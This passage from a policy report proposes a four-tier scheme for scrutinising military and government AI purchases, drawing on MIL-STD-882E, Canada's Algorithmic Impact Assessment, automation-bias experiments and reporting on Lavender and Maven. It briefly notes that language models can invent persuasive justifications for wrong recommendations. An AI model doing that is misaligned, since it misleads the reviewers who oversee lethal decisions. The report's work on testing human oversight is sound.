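The record should describe the worst credible error as well as the typical one. Even a minor error, such as a missing filter, could lead to disaster if enough unlikely events followed. If the office needs four unlikely events to get from the error to the harm, it should probably choose a more ordinary example.

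Canadian departments gather much the same facts before they score a system, including how long the effects of a decision last and whether they are reversible. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* recommends using a multidisciplinary team to do this. For a military purchase, the team should include someone who will use the software, since the program office may not know what happens to the output.

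### Military Standard 882E

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) is the main text of MIL-STD-882E. The Pentagon amended it on September 27, 2023, and GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists that amendment, Change 1, as the current version. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in a safety supplement issued on May 1. A new edition may eventually replace it. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but that a new edition still needed approval from the Pentagon's standards council.

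The method starts with the severity of a possible accident, which the standard calls a mishap. An accident falls into a category if it meets any one of the criteria. Environmental damage has a similar scale.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
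| Marginal | An injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | An injury that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

For hardware, engineers combine severity with the probability of an accident. Because software failure rates are so hard to estimate, for software they use its degree of control instead:

1. **Autonomous:** The software controls hardware, and nobody can reliably step in to prevent an accident.
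2. **Semi-autonomous:** The software controls hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in. This category also includes displays that an operator must act on immediately to prevent an accident.
3. **Redundant fault tolerant:** The software issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions. Several independent safeguards back it up.
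4. **Influential:** The software supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid an accident.
5. **No safety impact:** The software neither controls anything that affects safety nor supplies information about it.

"Semi-autonomous" has a different meaning here from the one in Directive 3000.09, where it depends on who selects the target.

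The control category and the severity together give a *criticality index* from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the *level of rigor*, the minimum work that engineers must do on the software.

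| Index | What engineers must analyse | Safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In depth |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In depth |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In depth |
| 4 | Nothing | Required |
| 5 | Nothing | None |

The autonomous interceptor could kill people, so its severity is Catastrophic. It gets index 1 whether or not an operator has time to stop it.

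The target-nomination tool could also kill people, but it controls no hardware. A program office could call it Influential, on the grounds that no strike happens if the commander does nothing. That gives the tool index 3, so nobody has to analyse its design or code. Autonomous software whose worst accident would make one worker miss a day of work also gets index 3.

A program can also skip the work more easily at index 3 than at index 1. If it leaves out the tasks for its index, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High at index 1, but only as Medium at index 3. A representative of the system's users must agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk, but the standard does not require this for a Medium one. The program could therefore skip the index 3 analysis of a targeting tool without formal agreement from its users, although an authorized official would still have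 to accept the risk.

The Influential label is open to challenge because it covers "safety-related" information, which the standard defines as involving Marginal or Negligible harm. Information behind a lethal decision is "safety-critical", a term used in the third control category. That category assumes several independent safeguards and gives index 2 for a Catastrophic accident. It would be odd to examine a tool without those safeguards less closely than one that has them, so index 2 is the least scrutiny that makes sense for the target-nomination tool. A program can write this into its own matrix with formal approval.

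The standard also discourages relying only on procedures, training and signs where an accident could kill or maim. An instruction telling commanders to check every nomination is a procedure, so it should not be the only protection.

Another limit for AI purchases is that the method defines a mishap as unintentional harm. A strike on the wrong house fits that definition awkwardly, since the commander meant to hit that house. Change 1 helps somewhat because, according to Hales (2023) in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, it added a definition of civilian harm and listed reducing such harm among the requirements a program might have to meet. But Hales mentions no change to the severity scale or the software matrix.

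The severity scale also stops at one death, so an error that kills one person ranks the same as one that kills 300. The scale can't rate the recruitment screener's errors, because a wrongly rejected applicant suffers no injury. Kapusta and colleagues observe that much of the literature on safety and risk was not designed for risks that involve no direct physical harm. Their own definition of harm includes effects on society and on the mission.

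They also note that no formal theory guarantees how a modern machine-learning model will behave, and that testers cannot try every condition. Reading an AI system's code will therefore usually reveal less than reading an ordinary program's. A buyer can copy the practice of asking for more analysis as severity rises, but for AI that analysis must also cover the training data and the model's behaviour.

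### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The current version dates from May 28, 2026.

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system "supports" a decision, and is therefore covered, if it gives an officer a score, a recommendation or even a summary while the officer is deciding. The guide lists résumé screeners as an example. US agencies can argue that a screener is not a principal basis for hiring, but that argument doesn't help a Canadian department, because it fills in the questionnaire and the questionnaire score determines how much scrutiny the screener gets.

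The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.

| Subject | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The impact questions cover people's rights, health and economic interests, the environment, and how long the effects last. The data questions include whether the system uses personal information and how secret its data is.

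Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, checks on data quality, audit trails and ways to challenge a decision. If a system earns at least 62 of these points, or 80 per cent, the department reduces its risk score by 15 per cent. A system with 95 of the 169 possible risk points scores 56 per cent, which is Level III. The deduction lowers it to about 81 points, or 48 per cent, which is Level II. A system with all 169 risk points would still be at Level IV after the deduction.

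The level determines what the department must do. The duties below come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a proposed revision of the rules behind the questionnaire.

| Level | Score | Typical effects | Outside experts | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief, easy to reverse | None | The system may | Assistant deputy minister |
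| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | At least one | The system may | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | High, possibly continuing, hard to reverse | At least one | A person | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent, irreversible | At least two | A person | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Departments must also explain decisions to the people affected. From Level II upwards, the explanation must be more detailed if the department refuses a benefit or service. At Levels III and IV, staff need recurring training that covers the technical side of the system.

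The April 2023 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no special approval for Levels I and II. The section numbers cited in the current questionnaire match neither the 2023 edition nor the 2024 proposal, so a buyer who wants to copy one of the directive's requirements should check the latest text first.

The bottom level can require little scrutiny. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* records 30 risk points and 29 safeguard points for a machine-learning tool that helps officials manage employment insurance work. The safeguards earned no credit, but the tool was still at Level I. Under the rules applied to it, the department did not need an expert review, an analysis of effects on different groups or a notice to the public.

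A military buyer should be careful about copying the weights. The decision and impact questions are together worth only 60 points. A system with the worst possible answers to all of them, and no points elsewhere, would score 36 per cent and land in Level II. A system with no points for data can't score above 67 per cent, so it can't reach Level IV. A targeting tool would probably score many points for data because its sources are secret, but secrecy is a poor reason to rank it highly when the main danger is that people could die.

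The questionnaire also treats unknown answers too generously. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer chooses the option with the lowest score. Buyers often know little about a vendor's model early in a purchase, so the total can be too low even if nobody is trying to lower it. A buyer who borrows the questionnaire should choose the option with the highest score until the vendor answers. This would also give vendors a reason to reply.

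Canada has a check on the scoring. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells outside experts to begin by comparing the answers with the evidence and confirming the level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should wait for the department to deal with them before continuing. But this review starts at Level II, so it does not catch systems wrongly placed in Level I.

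The questionnaire does not cover most of the five purchases. The forecaster, for example, makes no decision about a person's rights. The rules apply to Canada's Department of National Defence but not to the Canadian Armed Forces or to national security systems. When a national security system helps make an administrative decision, the Government of Canada still encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can.

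| Purchase | Military Standard 882E | Canada's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Spare-parts forecaster | Index 5 if a shortage has no effect on safety | Not covered |
| Recruitment screener | No category for the harm | Covered if a department uses it |
| Report sorter | Hard to score, because the harm depends on what others do with the reports | Not covered if it is a national security system |
| Target-nomination tool | Index 3 if the office calls it Influential; index 2 on a stricter reading | Not covered |
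| Autonomous interceptor | Index 1 | Not covered |

### Estimating the errors that nobody catches

Neither method has the buyer estimate how many people a system will actually harm. A rough figure takes one line of arithmetic:

*uncaught errors a year = decisions a year × error rate × share of errors not caught*

The figures below are invented.

| Purchase | Decisions a year | Error rate | Errors | Share caught | Uncaught errors |
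|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare-parts forecaster | 100,000 orders | 2% | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 |
| Recruitment screener | 20,000 applicants | 5% | 1,000 | 10% | 900 |
| Target-nomination tool | 1,000 nominations | 5% | 50 | 80% | 10 |

People catch few of the screener's errors because nobody interviews rejected applicants to find out whether they were suitable. Mistaken parts orders are easier to correct, since a supply officer may notice an order for 4,000 fan belts.

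The share of errors caught is usually the least reliable of the three inputs, so the buyer should also try a pessimistic value. If targeting staff caught 20 per cent of the errors instead of 80 per cent, 40 wrong nominations a year would get through.

A single error rate can also combine more and less harmful mistakes. The screener might reject a good applicant, who may lose a career as a result, or pass an unsuitable one to the interview stage, which wastes half an hour of an interviewer's time. If the vendor quotes one figure for both mistakes, the buyer should ask for separate rates and use the one for the more harmful mistake.

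### Why severity sets a floor

Each of the target-nomination tool's ten uncaught errors could send a missile into an occupied house, while most of the forecaster's leave a surplus part on a shelf. Ranking these purchases by the number of uncaught errors would ignore that difference and make the forecaster appear 100 times as serious as the tool.

Suppose the interceptor makes 50 firing decisions a year, gets 1 per cent of them wrong, and fires too fast for anyone to catch the mistake. The estimate is half an error a year, or one wrong shot every two years. That would put the interceptor last in the ranking, even though one wrong shot could bring down an airliner.

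An obvious fix is to multiply the number of errors by the harm each one does. If a wrong parts order costs $2,000, the forecaster's 1,000 errors cost $2 million a year. 882E puts one death in the same severity category as a loss of at least $10 million, so the targeting tool scores far worse even if only one of its ten errors kills somebody.

The calculation gives a sensible answer here, but it relies on an untested error rate. If a vendor claimed that its tool got only one nomination in 2,000 wrong, the estimate would fall from ten uncaught errors a year to one every ten years. The number of decisions is unreliable too. A command that nominates 1,000 targets in a quiet year might nominate that many in a week of war, but a single wrong strike is just as serious in either case.

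Severity should therefore set a minimum tier. If one credible error could kill someone, the purchase starts in the top tier, however rarely the buyer expects to use the system.

A good argument against this is that testing a system may cost about the same whether it makes 1,000 decisions a year or 100,000, so a buyer with few testers might prevent more harm by sending them to the busiest systems. For example, a benefits tool might wrongly stop payments to 50,000 families for a month. The office could restore every payment, but some families would have missed the rent and a few might have lost their homes. The total harm could be worse than that from a weapon that misfires once in ten years.

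Software can also repeat the same mistake across a whole organisation. Recruiting officers have different prejudices, so an applicant whom one of them dislikes might do well with another. But if the screener undervalues an applicant, every office that uses it could turn them away.

The argument shows that a large number of decisions should be able to raise a tier, but it is a much weaker reason for letting a small number lower one. To decide whether to raise the tier, the buyer can imagine a year's uncaught errors all happening on the same day. If that day would belong in a higher tier as a single event, the purchase moves up. A thousand wrong parts orders would be a $2 million problem that the supply command could sort out in a few weeks, so the forecaster stays in its tier. Wrongly turning away nine hundred people in one morning would be much more serious, and most of them would never learn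 of the error, so the screener moves up.

The drawback of the floor is that testers could spend months on a potentially lethal tool that a command uses five times a year. If the command can't spare the testers for that long, it can do those five jobs by hand. The estimate still helps set priorities within a tier, since two tools that could both kill people may differ greatly in how often they are likely to do so.

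### A four-tier ladder

The ladder below combines the severity floor with the one-day test. It has four tiers, partly for convenience. Two tiers would put the screener in the same tier as either the forecaster or the interceptor, and officials would spend much of their time arguing about boundaries if there were seven.

| Tier | Worst credible error | Where the five purchases go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It wastes money or time, and the organisation can put it right | Spare-parts forecaster in peacetime |
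| 2 | It sets someone back for weeks or months, but they can recover | Report sorter, if analysts get through every report the same day |
| 3 | It does lasting damage to someone's career, freedom or health | Recruitment screener; report sorter, if some reports go unread |
| 4 | It kills someone or does other grave harm that nobody can undo | Target-nomination tool; autonomous interceptor |

The buyer finds the tier that matches the worst credible result of one error, then applies the one-day test and moves the purchase to a higher tier if necessary. If two tiers seem equally plausible, the higher one is the safer starting point. Human review does not affect the tier at this stage.

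Applicants the screener wrongly rejects can often reapply the next year, which would put the screener in Tier 2, but the 900 uncaught errors move it to Tier 3.

The report sorter's tier depends more on the staffing of the analysts' office than on the software. If the analysts read all 600 reports by the evening, a bad ranking delays a report by a few hours, so the sorter stays in Tier 2, provided that urgent warnings are sent by another route. If they stop after 200 reports, a bad ranking can leave unread the one that would have cleared a suspect, so the sorter belongs in Tier 3.

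The interceptor is in Tier 4 even if Directive 3000.09 exempts it from senior review. The ladder can add scrutiny where the binding rules require little, but it cannot remove anything they require.

### Logistics in wartime

The forecaster is harder to assign to a tier in wartime. If a radar that guards a city breaks down and the depot has no replacement part, people could die in the next attack. But putting all wartime logistics in Tier 4 would require the buyer to test forecasts for windscreen wipers as thoroughly as it tests a targeting tool.

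Separating the parts makes more sense. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 yearly orders are for air-defence radars, medical helicopters and similar equipment. At the peacetime error rate, with half the errors caught, about five wrong orders a year would get through. The rate would probably rise in a war, because the software was trained on peacetime demand. At an error rate of 10 per cent, 25 would get through.

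Tier 3 seems about right for those parts. A shortage can contribute to deaths, but a mechanic can see an empty shelf, and the commander may have time to borrow a part or move another radar. If there is no spare radar and no time to find one, the forecast for that part belongs in Tier 4.

The buyer can also reduce the harm directly. If officers set a minimum stock for each critical part and the software cannot go below it, even a very bad forecast will leave some stock on the shelf. The forecaster could then stay in Tier 1 for everything above the minimum, as long as someone keeps the minimum up to date.

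### Tools that decide security clearances

A tool that helps decide who gets a security clearance may be labelled as human resources software, just like a leave calendar. But if it wrongly recommends refusing a clearance, someone may lose a job and struggle to find another in the same field. If it wrongly recommends granting one, a spy may learn the names of agents, who could then be killed.

Suppose the tool handles 10,000 cases a year. If it wrongly refuses 2 per cent, or 200 people, and a quarter of them win an appeal, 150 remain wrongly refused. If it wrongly clears 0.1 per cent, or ten people, the office may catch none of them because it has no reason to look at their cases again.

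Wrongful refusals alone would put the tool in Tier 3, and wrongful approvals could raise it to Tier 4. If investigators still check records and interview people who know the applicant, Tier 3 is reasonable because the approval rests on evidence that the software never handled. If the office clears low-risk applicants on the software's recommendation alone, the tool belongs in Tier 4.

Canada's rules treat this kind of decision as more than routine administration. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* extended the directive to hiring, performance management and security screening of the government's own employees. A vetting tool that counts as a national security system could still fall outside it.

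### An intelligence summary upstream of a strike

Suppose software summarises intercepted messages. An analyst uses the summaries to write an assessment, targeting staff add the assessment to a file on a possible target, and a commander reads the file before approving a strike. The software is three steps away from the strike, and its vendor may describe it as an office tool.

If 10,000 summaries a year feed into such files and 3 per cent contain a serious mistake, there are 300 mistakes. If the analysts catch 60 per cent of them, 120 remain. If the targeting staff then catch 90 per cent of those, 12 reach the commander, slightly more than the ten that got past the checks on the target-nomination tool. But if the targeting staff read only the analyst's assessment and not the original messages, they may catch almost none, and close to 120 could reach the commander.

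The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to the tier. The buyer should find the most serious action that regularly follows from the summaries and check whether it would rest on evidence the software had not processed. If the targeting staff work from the original messages and separate imagery, the summariser can go in Tier 3, one tier below the strike. If the summary is the only version anyone reads, the summariser belongs in Tier 4 with the targeting tool.

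The Department of Defense takes a similar approach to older software in 882E. When engineers connect existing software to a larger group of systems, they are supposed to reconsider its control category and look for ways it could contribute to an accident elsewhere. Before choosing the summariser's tier, the buyer should find out which offices receive the summaries and ask each one what it does with them.

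## Deciding how far human review lowers the tier

The ladder assigns each purchase a tier as though nobody checked the software's output, but someone usually does. Vendors often argue that a tool belongs in a lower tier because it only advises and a person decides. Several official schemes accept some form of this argument. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require senior review of a weapon if an operator selects its targets, the EU AI Act exempts some tools that don't materially influence a decision, and Military Standard 882E calls for less analysis of software that only informs an operator.

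How far human review lowers the tier depends largely on how many mistakes the reviewer catches. The target-nomination tool makes 50 wrong nominations a year, of which 10 get through if targeting staff catch 80 per cent and 40 get through if they catch 20 per cent.

### The case for relying on a person

A court can hold a commander, but not a program, responsible for a deadly strike, so the commander has a strong reason to check the evidence first. According to an article in JUSTICE, a law journal, only a commander can make the final decision to use force in the Israeli military, with or without AI. Mimran, a legal expert who has taken part in Israeli deliberations over targets, told SIGNAL Media that commanders may disregard the recommendations of Gospel, an Israeli system that proposes structures to attack.

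People also have knowledge that the software lacks. *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in the journal International Security, argues that clear human judgement becomes more valuable as machine learning makes statistical predictions easier to produce. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), add that wars produce little data on many of the things commanders want to predict. An analyst who understands the particular situation can fill some of that gap. For example, a local analyst might recognise a wedding party that the software has labelled a convoy.

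A reviewer can also reject a recommendation. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, points out that the law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. An officer who doubts a target nomination can usually drop it, and no attack takes place.

These are good reasons to keep a person in the decision. But a commander with full legal responsibility, years of local knowledge and the right to refuse can still approve a wrong target if nothing on the screen looks wrong.

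### Experiments on catching machine errors

Reviewers can err by relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies (*automation bias*) or by rejecting its advice when the advice deserves trust (*algorithm aversion*).

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

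The researchers estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore leave reviewers more trusting than no course would, though the study compared people who already differed and didn't train anyone. The figures also count every change of answer, good or bad, so they don't measure how many errors people caught.

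Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to get the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, a cadet had about an 8 per cent chance of switching to it, compared with about 18 per cent for a member of the public.

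This does not amount to a catch rate of 92 per cent. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer reviewing a nomination usually sees the machine's answer first. Judging by the number of rounds, the analysis also seems to include some in which a cadet was already wrong and the AI agreed. A cadet who kept that wrong answer would count as not having switched, even though nobody had caught the error. This could matter quite a lot, since the cadets got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right and the public got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing.

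The experiment didn't test whether people notice when a machine fails to raise an alert, which is the main danger with the report sorter. It also lasted about 12 minutes, so it can't show what happens in the tenth hour of a shift.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. This is sensible behaviour, but it should worry buyers because it means that a good test report can make reviewers less watchful. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied, so a tool's remaining errors may become harder to catch as it improves.

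*Black Box Warfare* (2026) found the opposite problem. The researchers tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a close replica of a real targeting tool, according to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The study found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky cautions that it is a single study with clear limits.

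The finding is good evidence against assuming that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. But it concerns only their willingness to approve strikes. An officer who distrusts the software might reject good and bad nominations alike, so a buyer still can't tell from the finding how many wrong targets would be approved.

More detailed information removed the difference between the human and the machine source, which helps if the details are true. Probasco and colleagues warn that large language models can invent justifications that match what the user expects, and that such explanations make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. The two aircraft experiments can't show how large this effect would be with a current model, because their "AI" was a label on advice that the researchers prepared. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal, also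 warns that AI assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

Human review might make other people less careful. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they trusted AI more when it came with some human control. If an analyst and a commander each check the output less carefully because they rely on the other's review, two reviews may catch little more than one.

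### What is known about Lavender

A well-known dispute over human review concerns Lavender, a tool the Israeli military has used in Gaza. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), Lavender scores residents by how likely they seem to belong to an armed group, and officers reportedly set the score above which a person can become a target.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published an account of an AI targeting system, based on intelligence sources. In the extract in Longreads (2024), one source describes spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. Officers reportedly did not have to examine the underlying intelligence, although they knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Ynet adds that, according to the sources, the military approved wide use after finding 90 per cent accuracy in a random sample.

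If those figures are right, about 1,000 of every 10,000 people marked would be marked in error, and reviewing all 10,000 would take just 56 hours of staff time. Confirming that a target is male would catch almost none of the errors that involve men.

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. Its full reply appears in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024).

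| Question | What sources told reporters | What the Israeli military says | What outsiders have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A system that marks suspected militants | "Simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources; the military uses no AI to predict who is a terrorist | An Israeli officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" in 2023; Human Rights Watch believes it is Lavender or uses the same technology |
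| How analysts reviewed its output | In about 20 seconds, often as a "rubber stamp" | Analysts must examine each target independently | Kahn and colleagues think the reports of review in seconds were probably wrong, and cite later reporting by the Washington Post |
| How often it was wrong | About 10 per cent of the time | Gives no figure | No independent error rate |
| How much the military relied on it | Officers had sweeping approval to use its lists early in the war | It is not a list of confirmed targets | Human Rights Watch could not document when or where forces used it, or what other intelligence they combined it with |

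*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems. The accounts may also conflict less than they seem to, because the military describes what its rules require while the sources describe what they did. Both could be accurate if analysts were ignoring the rules. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts partly compatible and treats the vetting after the machine's initial screening as the central question.

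Other reports conflict on whether a person reviews every AI-generated target. NZ Herald describes a process in which an analyst vets each recommendation and a senior officer then adds it to a list of targets. But The Conversation cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence office said that having a person review every target was "not feasible at all".

Whoever is right in the dispute over Lavender, a written rule that analysts must check every target is weak evidence that they do. A program office should ask for records of what reviewers opened, how long they spent on it and what they decided.

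### What is known about US operations

Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven Smart System before 2026. With 20 people, the corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. Citing a Bloomberg report, Kahn and colleagues call AI decision support a key part of how US forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

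These accounts cover speed and output, but not how long reviewers spent on each nomination, how many they rejected or how many wrong ones they missed. A vendor that points to Maven's use in Iran has shown that commanders found it useful, but not that they caught its mistakes. The fall in staff is also a reason for caution, since planners used to check one another's work.

### When a buyer may count human review

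The program office should count human review towards a lower tier only if reviewers have enough time, independent information, real authority to refuse and a manageable workload, and if a test with planted errors shows that they catch mistakes.

**Time per decision.** The office should work out how long reviewers would have for each decision in the busiest week it can plausibly expect. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. Two reviewers on ten-hour shifts would have 24 minutes for each of those 50 if they took no breaks. Whether that is enough depends on the evidence they have to read. The office can run an exercise to find out how fast reviewers can work before they start to miss errors.

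**Independent information.** A reviewer who sees only the tool's summary can check whether it is coherent but not whether it is true. The reviewer needs the original images, intercepts or reports, and preferably a chance to form a view before seeing the tool's answer, as the cadets did. The reviewer must also understand the material. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a language model that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer, and say it would be irresponsible to give it to a senior commander who lacks the background to spot its errors.

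Even good evidence can't help a reviewer assess options they never see. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias, where a commander sees several plausible targets but gives the machine's choice too much weight, from software that narrows the options before the commander knows there was a choice. Someone should therefore regularly check a sample of the options the tool left out.

Reviewers may have the authority to refuse on paper and still not feel free to use it. Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, observes that a commander who trusts their own judgement and is wrong may look negligent, while one who followed the AI can claim to have used the best tool available. An Israeli intelligence officer quoted by Ynet described constant pressure to supply more targets. The office should check that refusing a target nomination takes no more paperwork than approving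 it, and that a nomination lapses if the reviewer runs out of time. It should also ask whether any reviewer has refused a nomination, and what happened to those who did.

**Workload.** Probasco and colleagues warn that organisations may rush or understaff decisions because decision-support software appears to save so much labour. They recommend formal qualifications for operators involved in lethal operations, regular certification of their units and a designated officer who records AI incidents. These measures would help, but a qualified reviewer with 400 nominations to review by midnight is still likely to miss things. The buyer should set a maximum number of nominations per shift, and the command should pause the tool at that limit.

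**A measured catch rate.** The first four conditions make good review possible. To check whether it happens, testers run an exercise in which they mix known mistakes into a stream of genuine outputs and count how many the reviewers find. Reviewers may know that the exercise includes planted errors, but not which outputs they are. The mistakes should resemble those the tool really makes, and should be about as rare, because people look harder when every third item is wrong. Testers should also count the good nominations that reviewers reject, or a team could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The exercise has to run on a system that can't pass a target to a live weapon.

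Planting more errors gives the office a more precise estimate of the share that reviewers catch. In each row below, reviewers catch 80 per cent of the planted errors. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and they assume that the planted errors are a fair sample of the real ones.

| Planted errors | Caught | Plausible range for the true catch rate | Errors left from 50 wrong nominations |
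|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49–94% | 3–25 |
| 50 | 40 | 67–89% | 6–17 |
| 200 | 160 | 74–85% | 8–13 |

The buyer should plan on the low end of the range. Ten planted errors are enough to show that a review catches almost nothing, but too few to justify moving a purchase down a tier.

### What agreement and reversal rates show

Vendors and commands may instead offer the agreement rate (the share of recommendations that reviewers accept) or the reversal rate (the share they reject). Both are easier to obtain than a catch rate, but neither measures the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch.

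Suppose 50 of the target-nomination tool's 1,000 nominations are wrong, and reviewers reject 50. The agreement rate is 95 per cent whether they reject the 50 wrong ones, leaving no errors, or reject 50 at random, probably catching two or three errors and leaving 47 or 48.

A high agreement rate can mean that the tool is good or that nobody is checking, while a high reversal rate can mean careful review or algorithm aversion. Rejecting the machine's answer can also cause a disaster. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

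The reversal rate is more useful when the buyer already knows the tool's error rate from testing, because reviewers can't have caught more errors than the number of nominations they rejected. If 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and reviewers reject ten, they caught at most 20 per cent of the errors. Changes in how often reviewers agree with the tool can also help. If the tool and the kind of targets stay the same but the agreement rate climbs from 85 to 98 per cent as daily nominations triple, the reviewers are probably rushing.

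For some purchases, later reversals are even less informative. An applicant whom the recruitment screener wrongly rejects may never appeal, so a low number of successful appeals could mean only that few people knew they had grounds to appeal.

### How far the tier can move

If all five conditions hold, the buyer can rescore the purchase using only the errors that reviewers would miss at the low end of the measured range. Review should lower the tier by at most one step, because staffing and workload can change much faster than the software.

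The recruitment screener could qualify for a lower tier. It was in Tier 3 because 900 of its 1,000 yearly errors went uncaught. Suppose recruiting officers read every rejected application before seeing the score, and a test shows that they catch at least 95 per cent of wrongful rejections. That would leave about 50 people wrongly rejected each year, most of whom could reapply the next year, so Tier 2 would be reasonable. At 80 per cent, 200 people would still be wrongly rejected, and the buyer should probably keep the screener in Tier 3. If the tool rejects 10,000 people a year and each application takes 15 minutes to read, the review would take 2,500 hours of staff time, which the office would have to supply to claim the lower tier.

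The target-nomination tool should stay in Tier 4. Even if staff caught 95 per cent of its 50 wrong nominations a year, two or three would get through, and each could kill someone. To cut that to one every ten years, staff would have to catch 99.8 per cent. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, they would have to catch about 1,500 planted errors without a miss, a larger test than most commands could realistically run. Human review is still essential for this tool, since it could prevent dozens of wrongful strikes, but it doesn't justify weaker testing of the software.

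The report sorter gets no reduction in tier while 400 of its 600 daily reports go unread, because nobody reviews its decision to rank them at the bottom. If an analyst read 20 of the 400 at random each day, the office would catch only about 5 per cent of the missed warnings, but it could estimate how many there were.

The interceptor gets no reduction either, because nobody has time to check its individual shots.

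## Setting tests, evidence and contract terms for each tier

Once a purchase has a tier, the program office needs to know what to ask the vendor for, who will check it and who may approve the purchase. The table gives the minimum for each tier. Each tier also includes the documents, tests and contract rights of the tiers below it, and any binding rule that requires more still applies.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
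|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Documents** | Statement of use; vendor's description of the model and its training data | Separate rates for each kind of error; known limitations | Assessment of whom errors would harm; list of components | Assurance case |
| **Tests** | Replay of past records; automated security scan | Trial with the people who will use the tool | Separate results for each group and setting; attempts to fool the system | Realistic exercises against an opponent who adapts; tests of the controls that stop the system |
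| **Tester** | Program office | Someone outside the program office | Test team with a different chief | Independent test organisation that reports straight to the approving official |
| **Approval** | Program manager | Head of the office that will use the tool | Senior official with no stake in the schedule | Top official of the service or department |
| **Monitoring** | Yearly check | Quarterly check of a sample | Monthly check, including of cases the tool rejected or ranked low | Continuous, with a named officer who can switch the system off |
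| **Contract rights** | Notice of model changes; return of data on exit | Access for testing; logs | Incident reports; audits; right to keep the old model | Payment tied to test results; vendor's help with investigations |

### Why each requirement starts where it does

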